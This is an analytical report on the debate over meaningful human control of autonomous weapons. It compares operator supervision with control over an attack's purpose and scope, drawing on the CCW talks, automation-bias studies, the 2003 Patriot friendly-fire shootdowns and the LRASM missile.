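# Meaningful human control over weapons: operator supervision or control over the purpose and scope of attacks

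## What is meaningful human control, and what is in dispute?

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for weapons. It requires people to have enough control over the use of force for that use to be acceptable. Its advocates apply it mainly to weapons that can find and strike targets by themselves. The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, and campaigners, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments have since adopted it or something similar. They have not agreed on what it requires. Some think it requires an operator who watches the weapon and can approve or stop each strike, while others think it requires control over earlier decisions about an attack's purpose, what the weapon may hit, and where, for how long and how often.

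### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, is an example already in service. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there while its sensor scans for radar emissions, and when a signal matches a stored pattern, it dives on the source and explodes. The crew chose the area and the kind of target, but not that particular radar, which they may not have known was there. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), cites the Harpy as a mobile weapon that operates without human approval of the specific target.

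The three verbs in the definition describe successive steps. To identify is to match sensor readings against a target profile, the set of readings that the weapon treats as signs of a target, such as a shape, a heat signature or, for the Harpy, a radar signal. To select is to choose one matching object to strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes engaging a target as applying force to it. A weapon can take all three steps without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a sensor reading sets them off, not a person's decision about the particular victim. It excludes decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide whether to strike.

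Diplomats have disagreed over whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the word "identify". Some delegations wanted a weapon to count as autonomous only if it identified targets, selected among them and fired, all by itself, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*, a bulletin by a group that monitors disarmament talks. That definition would exclude a weapon that selects among targets a person has already identified and then fires, whereas a definition without "identify" would include it. The talks' chair dropped the word for part of 2025 and then restored it, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

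The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the government experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", states explicitly that a weapon can still count as autonomous when a person sets its target profile. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished between attacks whose planners have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and attacks whose planners have named only a class of targets, leaving the system to determine which members to strike. In the second case, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This includes the Harpy, because "any radar of this type inside this area" is a class.

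That gap between the class and the individual target is the reason for concern about control. The ICRC points out that the user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. Armed forces have so far kept the gap small. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. A human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. Because tight limits and live supervision have usually been used together, it is hard to tell from existing practice which matters more. The ICRC also reports a trend towards looser limits on where armed forces may use such weapons and against what targets.

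Military writers describe an operator as "in the loop" if the weapon needs the operator's approval for each strike, and "on the loop" if the weapon proceeds unless the operator stops it. The rapid-fire guns that protect ships against incoming missiles can run with an operator on the loop. Once the Harpy has been launched, nobody approves which radar it attacks.

### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, applies to these weapons as it does to any others. It imposes three main duties on people who attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks at combatants and military targets, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes verifying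 the target, choosing suitable weapons and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. In a 2016 background paper for Article 36, its managing partner Richard Moyes stressed that these rules apply to humans, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In his account, a machine that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is carrying out a process that the commander should have anticipated when judging the attack lawful, and is not itself applying the law.

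Those judgements fall at different points of the targeting process, the sequence of military decisions that runs from setting an objective to striking a target and assessing the result. In between, militaries gather intelligence, analyse the surroundings, identify targets and weigh civilian harm. An operator approves a strike late in the sequence, after other people or machines have done most of this work. In 2014, UNIDIR asked whether meaningful human control was equally necessary at each stage, and the disagreement described below is largely about that question.

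The main forum for the debate is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, its members first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts (GGE) in 2016. Since 2023 the group's task has been to draft elements of a possible agreement. Support for some form of human control grew early. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), found that at least nine states referred to the concept in 2014 and at least 27 in 2015. The group's drafts instead use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In November 2026 the treaty's 128 parties, who decide by consensus,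 gave the group two more years and left open whether the result will be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. It released the critique on 23 April, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and publicised it in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). A British minister had promised parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had written that it was "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires on the basis of its own sensors.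 The ministry thought this would be legal, provided the system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. The words "human control" ruled out very little if the minister's promise was compatible with the doctrine note, and Article 36 warned that the policy risked being "so ambiguous as to be meaningless".

In 2013, Article 36 set out what "meaningful" should mean in practice. The operator and others who plan the attack need information about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's effects and why any specific object has been identified as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 also argued that setting some mission parameters cannot be sufficient, because nobody envisages a weapon for which humans set none. This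 formula already contains elements of both later readings, since it requires a human act at the start of each attack and knowledge of what the attack is supposed to accomplish.

By 2015 Article 36 (2015) was telling the British government that control must be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. The following year Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Moyes turned this into the second of two premises. They stated both in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for the Geneva delegates:

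1. Most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
2. A human who simply presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

The two premises rule out weapons that nobody controls and weapons whose human controller is a formality, but they leave everything in between open. Roff and Moyes intended this. They used "meaningful" as a placeholder for what diplomats still had to work out, and then proposed elements of control to define it. When critics called the word vague, Moyes replied in the Article 36 background paper that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question unanswered.

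The premise about the fire button separates a person's place in the chain of events from that person's control over the outcome. Under this premise, someone can perform the last human act before a strike, with full power to withhold it, and still lack meaningful control. The premise does not settle what the person would have to understand. Knowing that the object on the screen really is a truck is a different kind of clarity from knowing why anyone wants it destroyed.

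### Two readings

UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions, or the individual attack. Article 36 had specified control over individual attacks, and Human Rights Watch and IHRC agreed that control over "overall operations" would not be enough. But in law, one attack may include several strikes on several objects, as Article 36 acknowledged, as long as it is bounded in space, time or concept. A commander might reasonably treat a group of fighting vehicles in a small and familiar area as the object of one attack. If the vehicles are spread over a wide region that the commander knows little about, this becomes unreasonable at some point, but the law does not specify that point. Requiring control over each attack is therefore different from requiring control over each strike.

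On one reading, which this report calls operator supervision, a weapon is under meaningful human control when a person monitors it while it runs and can approve, veto or stop each strike.

On the alternative reading, a weapon is under meaningful human control when people control the purpose and scope of its attacks. They decide what each attack is for, and so which targets are worth striking and why. They also set limits on the kinds of target the weapon may strike, the area and duration of its attacks, and the number of engagements.

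Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that in 2025 the chair of the Geneva talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control or oversight during selection and engagement, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. In September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the experts' text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC wants both kinds of control, with limits on targets, duration and area as well as effective supervision and the ability to intervene. The parties disagree about whether either kind is indispensable, and whether a good deal of one can make up for the absence of the other.

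In the law of war, "purpose" can describe an object as well as an attack. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object can be a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use, where "purpose" means its intended future use. A civilian ferry that an army plans to requisition for its troops next week may be a military objective by purpose. The purpose of an attack on that ferry is a separate matter, and might be to keep reinforcements from crossing a strait. A tank is a military objective by nature, whatever the attacker hopes to gain by destroying it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urges states to confine autonomous weapons to objectives by nature, which would limit the scope of attacks. It argues that other objects change status too easily. For example, a civilian bus might carry soldiers for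 a while but be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose software selects vehicles to destroy and sends an operator an image and location for each, with a request to confirm the strike. She confirms every strike, though she could refuse any of them. She does not know why the vehicles were selected or what destroying them would achieve, and neither do her superiors, who accepted the software's list unchanged. In a second case, a commander has to get a rescue helicopter past an enemy air-defence radar. He sends one loitering munition to attack that type of radar, limiting it to a single strike within twenty minutes on a stretch of empty hillside that his staff surveyed the same morning. Jamming cuts the link after launch, and nobody can watch the munition or call it back.

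The console case has operator supervision but no control over purpose and scope, and the hillside case has the reverse. Each reading therefore accepts a case that is open to objection. The woman at the console closely resembles the button-presser who, for Roff and Moyes, did not exercise meaningful control. A defender of supervision can answer that she should have better information, but the information she lacks is largely about the purpose of the strikes, so this answer relies partly on the rival reading. The commander can do nothing if a civilian repair crew drives up to the radar in the fifteenth minute, although attackers are legally expected to cancel or suspend an attack that has become unlawful. He can reply that such a visit was very unlikely on this hillside during those twenty minutes, but he could not say the same of an attack in a town.

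## Does an operator who supervises a weapon control it?

Operator supervision is appealing because planners cannot foresee everything that will happen between launch and impact, and a supervisor can respond to what they missed. If the munition over the hillside had carried a camera and kept its radio link, for example, someone could have called off the attack when the repair crew drove up.

### The case for a supervisor

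Some surprises come from the weapon itself. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the software of the American Patriot air-defence system as "brittle", meaning that it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley writes that these situations are left to the human operators, if they have the time and expertise to deal with them. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

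Surprises can also come from outside the weapon. After launch, headquarters may learn that a convoy is friendly, or soldiers may drop their rifles and raise their hands when the weapon has already matched them to its target profile. As an example of what people can notice, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told the British House of Lords about US marines in Afghanistan who had caught a group of insurgents in an alley (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The marines were about to shoot when they saw that the men were carrying a coffin, so they lowered their guns, took off their helmets and let the men pass. Sharkey said a programmer could teach a weapon to spare people with coffins, but then all insurgents would carry them. The marines were in the alley themselves, though, and someone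 watching a machine's camera feed might not have noticed the coffin.

Supervision is also easy to write into a rule. An inspector can check that a weapon has an operator, a live picture and a working stop button. Checking that a commander understood the purpose of an attack is much harder. And supervision leaves someone to answer for the result. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) points out that nobody can punish a machine or hold it morally responsible, but an armed force can discipline an operator who fails to override a weapon when procedures require it. Britain's Ministry of Defence similarly told the committee that there "remains a need for a conscious, accountable human actor".

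### Sharkey's five levels of control

How much a supervisor can do depends on which tasks the weapon leaves to a person. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machinery and gave a verdict on each level:

1. *A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.* This is Sharkey's ideal. The commander or operator knows the target area at the time of the attack, can react to changes since the planning, has time to think about the target and the likely incidental harm, and can quickly break off.
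2. *A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack.* This could be acceptable if the person really deliberates about the targets. A ranked list is risky because people tend to accept whatever is at the top.
3. *A program selects a target and a human must approve it.* This is unacceptable, because operators come to trust the program's choice and stop looking for evidence against it.
4. *A program selects a target and a human has a restricted time to veto it.* This is unacceptable too. The deadline leaves no room for doubt, and the attack goes ahead by default, which in Sharkey's view undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians.
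5. *A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.* This is unacceptable because nobody controls the choice of target or the use of force.

Sharkey therefore rejects both standard forms of operator supervision, in which the operator must approve a strike ("in the loop") or can veto it ("on the loop"), even though the operator can prevent a strike in both.

His reasons are psychological. Slow, deliberate reasoning takes attention, and stress or haste easily disrupts it. Fast, automatic reasoning works well for riding a bicycle or playing tennis, but it is dangerous in targeting. People reasoning this way suppress doubt, so they treat a possibly legitimate target as a definite one. They invent causes and intentions, so someone who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. They tend to accept suggestions, including a computer's. They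 also ignore missing evidence, and may assume that a man firing a rifle is hostile because they haven't looked around and seen the wolf that is hunting his goats.

In Sharkey's ideal, the operator supervises the weapon and also considers whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, which requires knowing what the attack is meant to achieve. That knowledge is part of control over purpose and scope, the rival reading of meaningful human control.

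Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted the scale but described the veto differently. In their version, a human supervises the weapon and can override its choices and abort the attack, but they do not mention restricted time. This matters because much of Sharkey's case against vetoes is an objection to short deadlines, which applies far less to someone who has ten minutes to object than to someone who has ten seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini also proposed that the required level of control vary with where a weapon is deployed and how it performs its tasks.

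By 2023 Sharkey himself was allowing for such differences. He told the committee that weapons which shoot down incoming shells and missiles were "okay", because they are defensive and strike military objects, though the operator of such a weapon may have only a few seconds to veto a strike. But he objected to a further use of one of them, the German MANTIS. He said that, according to the manufacturer's small print, it can also locate the mortar that fired a shell. If it then fired at that spot by itself, nobody would have checked whether the mortar was in the middle of a village. The two uses differ in scope, that is, in what the weapon may strike and where, even though an operator might have the same veto in both.

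### Miller's defence of some on-the-loop weapons

Miller agrees that armed forces should not use weapons that nobody can override. He argues that machines cannot recognise innocence, rights or mercy, so a morally responsible person has to control them. He also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override when they could include one. (Jamming is one reason, as on the hillside, because an override is useless without a link.) He thinks armed forces should prefer a weapon that needs approval for each strike where it is fit for the job. But he holds that in some kinds of combat only an on-the-loop weapon will work, and that some on-the-loop weapons are morally acceptable.

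With each of Miller's on-the-loop weapons, commanders jointly decide before the mission what the weapon may attack, for instance all enemy combatants in a given area. The weapon picks individual targets within those limits, waits briefly so that a human can override it, and then fires. Miller describes three circumstances in which an armed force might use such a weapon.

In the easiest case, the operators always have enough time and information to judge with reasonable reliability whether to intervene. They have the veto that Sharkey describes, but without the short deadline.

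Next, Miller imagines a warship under attack from a squadron of crewed aircraft, in waters with no civilians. There are too many attackers for anyone to judge each one. The operator can stop the whole process before it starts or at any moment afterwards, and is responsible for doing so when necessary. Miller thinks the operator is not morally required to judge each aircraft separately. He acknowledges that the weapon might misidentify an ally's planes.

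The hardest case is a single suicide attacker about to destroy much of a city, with civilians close by. Miller thinks morality does require an informed judgement about the individual target in this case, but nobody has time to make one. An operator could press the stop button, but only without that judgement. He calls this an acute dilemma and thinks using the weapon could still be justified, because the harm from letting the attacker through would be massive.

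Supervision is an effective check when operators have time to judge each target. On the warship, the operator makes only one decision about the whole engagement, and over the city the operator cannot supervise with any understanding. So Miller defends the weapon at sea largely by pointing to the absence of civilians, and over the city by pointing to the size of the disaster it is meant to prevent. Both reasons concern the scope and purpose of the attack. His argument is a plausible defence of certain on-the-loop weapons, but it depends only partly on the operator's veto.

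Even the easiest case depends on operators using the time and information they have. Miller himself warns that the people who verify targets must resist relying too heavily on the machine's selections.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice despite good evidence that they should follow it.

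Sharkey's verdict on approval rests partly on an experiment that M. L. Cummings published in 2006. She tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who had to approve them were significantly less accurate.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much broader test with roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they each did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly obscured. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.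 The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training, and chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. That figure understates how readily they deferred to advice, since advice that agreed with their first answer gave them no reason to change it. They switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer to match the AI's more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with perfect practice scores.

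Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one is using the advice well. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at whether switches improved the answer. Among people who had done badly in practice, switches were right only about half the time for those who knew least about AI, roughly what following random advice would produce, and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those who knew most.

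Participants were also barely better than chance at the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 2.5. People who are that bad at a task have little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. The experiment shows that unskilled people lean on advice and are poor at telling good advice from bad, but it is much weaker evidence about how a trained crew would behave.

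Horowitz and Kahn defended their choice of participants by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from the public at this task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested that assumption by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with a demographically similar public sample from several countries. Respondents identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then reconsider. The findings are limited, but they suggest that military education and exposure to AI affect how people use such advice. The public's results may therefore not apply directly to soldiers. Cadets are still students, though, and neither experiment had anyone work with a real weapon for a long shift.

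Hawley argues that people are very poor at staying alert through long shifts in which a machine does the work and almost nothing happens. An American general who had to deal with this problem described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Each uneventful month also makes the machine seem more trustworthy. Operators lose situational awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what is going on around them. When something goes wrong, they notice it late and need time to work out what is happening before they can intervene sensibly.

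### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot air-defence battery tracks objects in the sky by radar, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Patriot crews had these powers, which are the ones operator supervision requires, when their missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

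On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew on the ground watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

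The investigators found many contributing causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot crew had not loaded one set of identification codes. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

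Sharkey cites the Patriot shootdowns as errors that come from having to veto quickly. But according to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to engage and launched the missile, so a rule requiring the crew's approval would not have saved the aircraft.

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Hawley, commanders had added a human check in response to the loss of the Tornado. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the launchers could not fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were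 in automatic mode, the order had the effect of an order to fire. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and its seeker found the F/A-18.

The official account is shorter and harder on the soldiers. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the findings of US Central Command, says that two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain how. Hawley maintains that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. If Hawley is right, the second shootdown casts particular doubt on supervision as a form of control, because the extra human check itself triggered the launch, and the person in charge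 of the check did not know or had forgotten what the machine would do next.

The aftermath bears on the argument that supervision leaves someone to answer for the result. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence, since the Tornado was shot down in accordance with the existing procedures and rules of engagement. After the loss of the F/A-18, Hawley writes, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. But *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes a Central Command spokeswoman who said that no disciplinary action was warranted. The pilot's father, an Air Force veteran, said that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible. These outcomes may well have been fair, but they show that an operator can be present, identifiable and able to stop the weapon while many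 of the causes of an error lie in training, software and communications that other people chose.

The incidents also weaken the argument that supervision is easy to inspect. For roughly 20 years, US rules had required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, but nobody had clearly defined it. Hawley found that developers and users considered the requirement met even when human control amounted to little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". An inspector can easily confirm that an operator is present, but needs realistic and demanding tests to find out whether that operator could recognise a false track within a minute.

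The Defense Science Board put part of the blame on a mismatch between the way Patriot was operated and the conditions of the war. Its protocol was largely automatic and its operators trusted the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. At that ratio, even a computer that very rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile will produce some false alarms, and a crew that trusts every alarm will act on them. The board called for more operator involvement and control. An Army briefing had already recommended running the batteries manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

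However, accident inquiries cannot show how often supervision worked, because when a crew stops a mistaken engagement there is no accident to investigate. Human judgement did not guarantee safety even without Patriot's software. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. Some remedies did not involve the operator at all. Before the war, and without time pressure, experts could have worked out tighter criteria for what counted as a missile, which would have limited the scope of Patriot's attacks.

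### A workload example

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one suspicious track to judge. Militaries may want one person to supervise many weapons, which could leave that person less time to judge each target.

In an invented example, one operator supervises 20 weapons, each weapon presents a target every five minutes, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. The weapons together present 240 targets an hour, and the operator would need two hours to check them all.

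The operator could spend 15 seconds on each target and do every check badly, or do proper checks and leave 120 targets an hour unexamined. If the weapons need her approval to fire, those 120 strikes are delayed and some targets get away, which gives her commanders a reason to press her to work faster. If the weapons fire unless she objects, they strike 120 targets an hour that nobody has checked. An approval rule and a veto rule can give much the same results when an attentive operator supervises one weapon, but they give different results when she supervises 20.

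Each weapon takes up a tenth of her time, so she could keep up with ten if the targets arrived at perfectly regular intervals. In practice several may appear at once. Suppose instead that they arrive at random and she takes them in order. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts a check:

W = ρs / 2(1 − ρ)

Here *s* is the length of a check and *ρ* is the share of her time spent on checks. With five weapons, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 15 seconds. With nine weapons, ρ is 0.9 and the average wait is 135 seconds, even though a tenth of her time is free. If a weapon allows one minute for a veto, that wait is too long for her to stop it.

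The 30-second figure also favors the view that supervision gives the operator control, because it covers only checking that the weapon has identified the object correctly. Working out whether destroying the object would serve any purpose could take much longer.

### Schwarz's objection

The evidence so far concerns operators who are tired, rushed or too trusting, but who could in principle check the weapon independently. Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that they are independent at all. She argues that an AI-supported weapon shapes its operator's judgement before the operator uses that judgement to check it, because the operator sees the battlefield through the weapon's displays, chooses among the options it presents and works at its pace. Her argument conflicts with the usual view of a weapon as a neutral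 tool that its user directs.

Schwarz takes her standard for moral agency from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. To exercise moral agency under this standard, a person has to see herself as a responsible agent, know enough to foresee the likely outcomes, and reach the decision by a process that is her own, free of undue influence. Schwarz thinks AI-supported weapons interfere with these conditions in several ways.

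Operators tend to treat an opaque machine as an expert with reasons for what it recommends, and so defer to it, though those reasons may be nothing like their own. Schwarz gives the example of a neural network that appeared to distinguish wolves from dogs but was responding to the snow that more often appeared behind wolves. Someone who saw only the label "wolf" would not know this. By contrast, Schwarz thinks an operator usually knows enough about a human commander's training, preferences and prejudices to have some idea when to challenge an order. A system built to act within seconds also pushes people to act rather than reflect. Schwarz fears that people who leave such decisions to machines will eventually lose the ability to make them, which she calls a de-skilling of moral faculties. She still considers meaningful human control useful as a legal safeguard, but doubts that anyone can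 exercise it over these weapons in a morally adequate way.

The Tornado case fits her description well. The Patriot system had already misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile when the crew had to decide whether to fire. Their screen showed the symbol for such a missile, with no sign that the object might be an aircraft, and their training had taught them to believe it.

People also defer to other people, though. When Horowitz and Kahn described the advisers as extensively trained, people changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI. Soldiers have always had to act on reports they could not verify, and few people would conclude that those soldiers never exercised moral agency. Schwarz shows that these systems influence judgement, but her conclusion also requires that no feasible training or design could leave an operator independent enough to catch serious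 errors. Her claim about de-skilling is a prediction, and the nearest evidence, in Hawley, concerns pilots, who lose basic flying skills when they depend too much on automated controls. It is uncertain whether moral judgement decays in the same way.

If Schwarz is right, moving control to an earlier stage would not be enough to solve the problem, because commanders who approve target lists made by software also rely partly on a machine for their view of the war.

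### Training, better displays and fewer weapons

Defenders of supervision can accept most of this evidence and reply that armed forces have supervised badly, and that they could train operators better, redesign the displays and give each person fewer weapons to watch.

After 2003, according to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It added oversight to the decision to fire and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications, using incidents like those in Iraq. But it did not lengthen the training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In later tests, crews continued to make similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley thinks operators need long practice with hard cases to learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely. The Army has not fully tried this, so the crews' continued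 mistakes do not show that better training would fail.

The experiments offer limited support. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, the people with the most background in AI followed its advice least often, and those who had done badly during practice used it more accurately if they knew more about AI. But the researchers measured participants' existing background rather than teaching them about AI, so other differences between participants may explain the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military education has an effect, but it did not test a particular course either. Schwarz also objects that AI systems need frequent software updates, so an operator who has learned how a system behaves may find that it no longer behaves that way.

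The evidence that better displays would help comes mainly from accidents. The Defense Science Board wanted changes to Patriot's software and displays that would give operators more control over the system's major actions. Hawley complains that automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. A prominent warning that the batteries would fire as soon as their launchers were ready might have saved the F/A-18. These inferences are sensible, but they are weaker evidence than a trial in which operators with a new display caught more errors than operators with the old one.

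Giving each operator fewer weapons leaves more time to check each attack. In the invented example, an operator with five weapons has half of each hour free, but she may not use that time well. The Patriot crew that mistakenly fired on the Tornado had about a minute for a single track, twice as long as the check in the example. They lacked information and a reason to doubt the computer. Having fewer weapons to supervise could even make the job duller, which would make it harder to stay alert.

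Closer supervision can also endanger the people a weapon defends. Hawley criticises Patriot, but he believes that a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people who tried to control each interception would be overwhelmed. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get authorisation, and in Hawley's judgement the rule took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have done.

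## When does human control become meaningless?

The Patriot crews that destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003 had every power that operator supervision requires. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, conclude that in some situations human control over air-defence systems has become effectively meaningless. In 2014, six months after the first Geneva talks, Heather Roff observed on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that states and campaigners had rallied behind the phrase "meaningful human control" without being clear what it required. She suggested that the debate might start from failures of control, because meaningless control would perhaps be easier to describe.

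### Two colleagues and one missile

Roff started from a disagreement between two colleagues about the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which Lockheed Martin makes for the US armed forces. One colleague called it an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages a target. The other said it was not autonomous because a person selects the targets before launch. Roff thought both were right.

They can both be right because "select" covers two different choices. Before launch, a person chooses a group of enemy ships, or the patch of sea where they should be. The missile then travels a long way, often through jamming that cuts it off from satellites and radio links. It steers around threats, searches for the ships and picks one to hit, by a method that was still undisclosed when Roff wrote. Roff (2016), in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, later asked what "select" and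 "intervention" mean in the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and thought the questions were subtler than they seem.

Defense Media Network describes a test in which an LRASM anti-ship missile picked up the radio emissions of three target ships, identified the right one and began the attack by itself. Its infrared seeker then guided it to within several feet of the programmed impact point. Somebody had specified the ship for that test, but the description may be vaguer in a war. According to NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a US Navy page, the missile can find a specific target from relatively imprecise information. As that information becomes less precise, more of the identification is left to the missile.

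Others besides Roff's colleagues disagreed about LRASM. Stop Killer Robots' *Missile systems and human control* records that Mark Gubrud of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the group Sharkey chairs, described the missile as artificial intelligence operating outside human control. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied in effect that a person selects its targets. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, called the missile autonomous in *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype* (2013) and semi-autonomous on a later page, *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile*.

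Gubrud (2015) explains that under a 2012 Pentagon directive, three senior officials had to certify an autonomous weapon before it received development funding and again before it entered service. Semi-autonomous weapons were exempt. The directive defined these as weapons intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a human operator had selected, and the Pentagon classified LRASM, an anti-ship missile, as semi-autonomous. But the directive did not specify how narrow a group had to be, or whether an operator could select it by type, location or behaviour.

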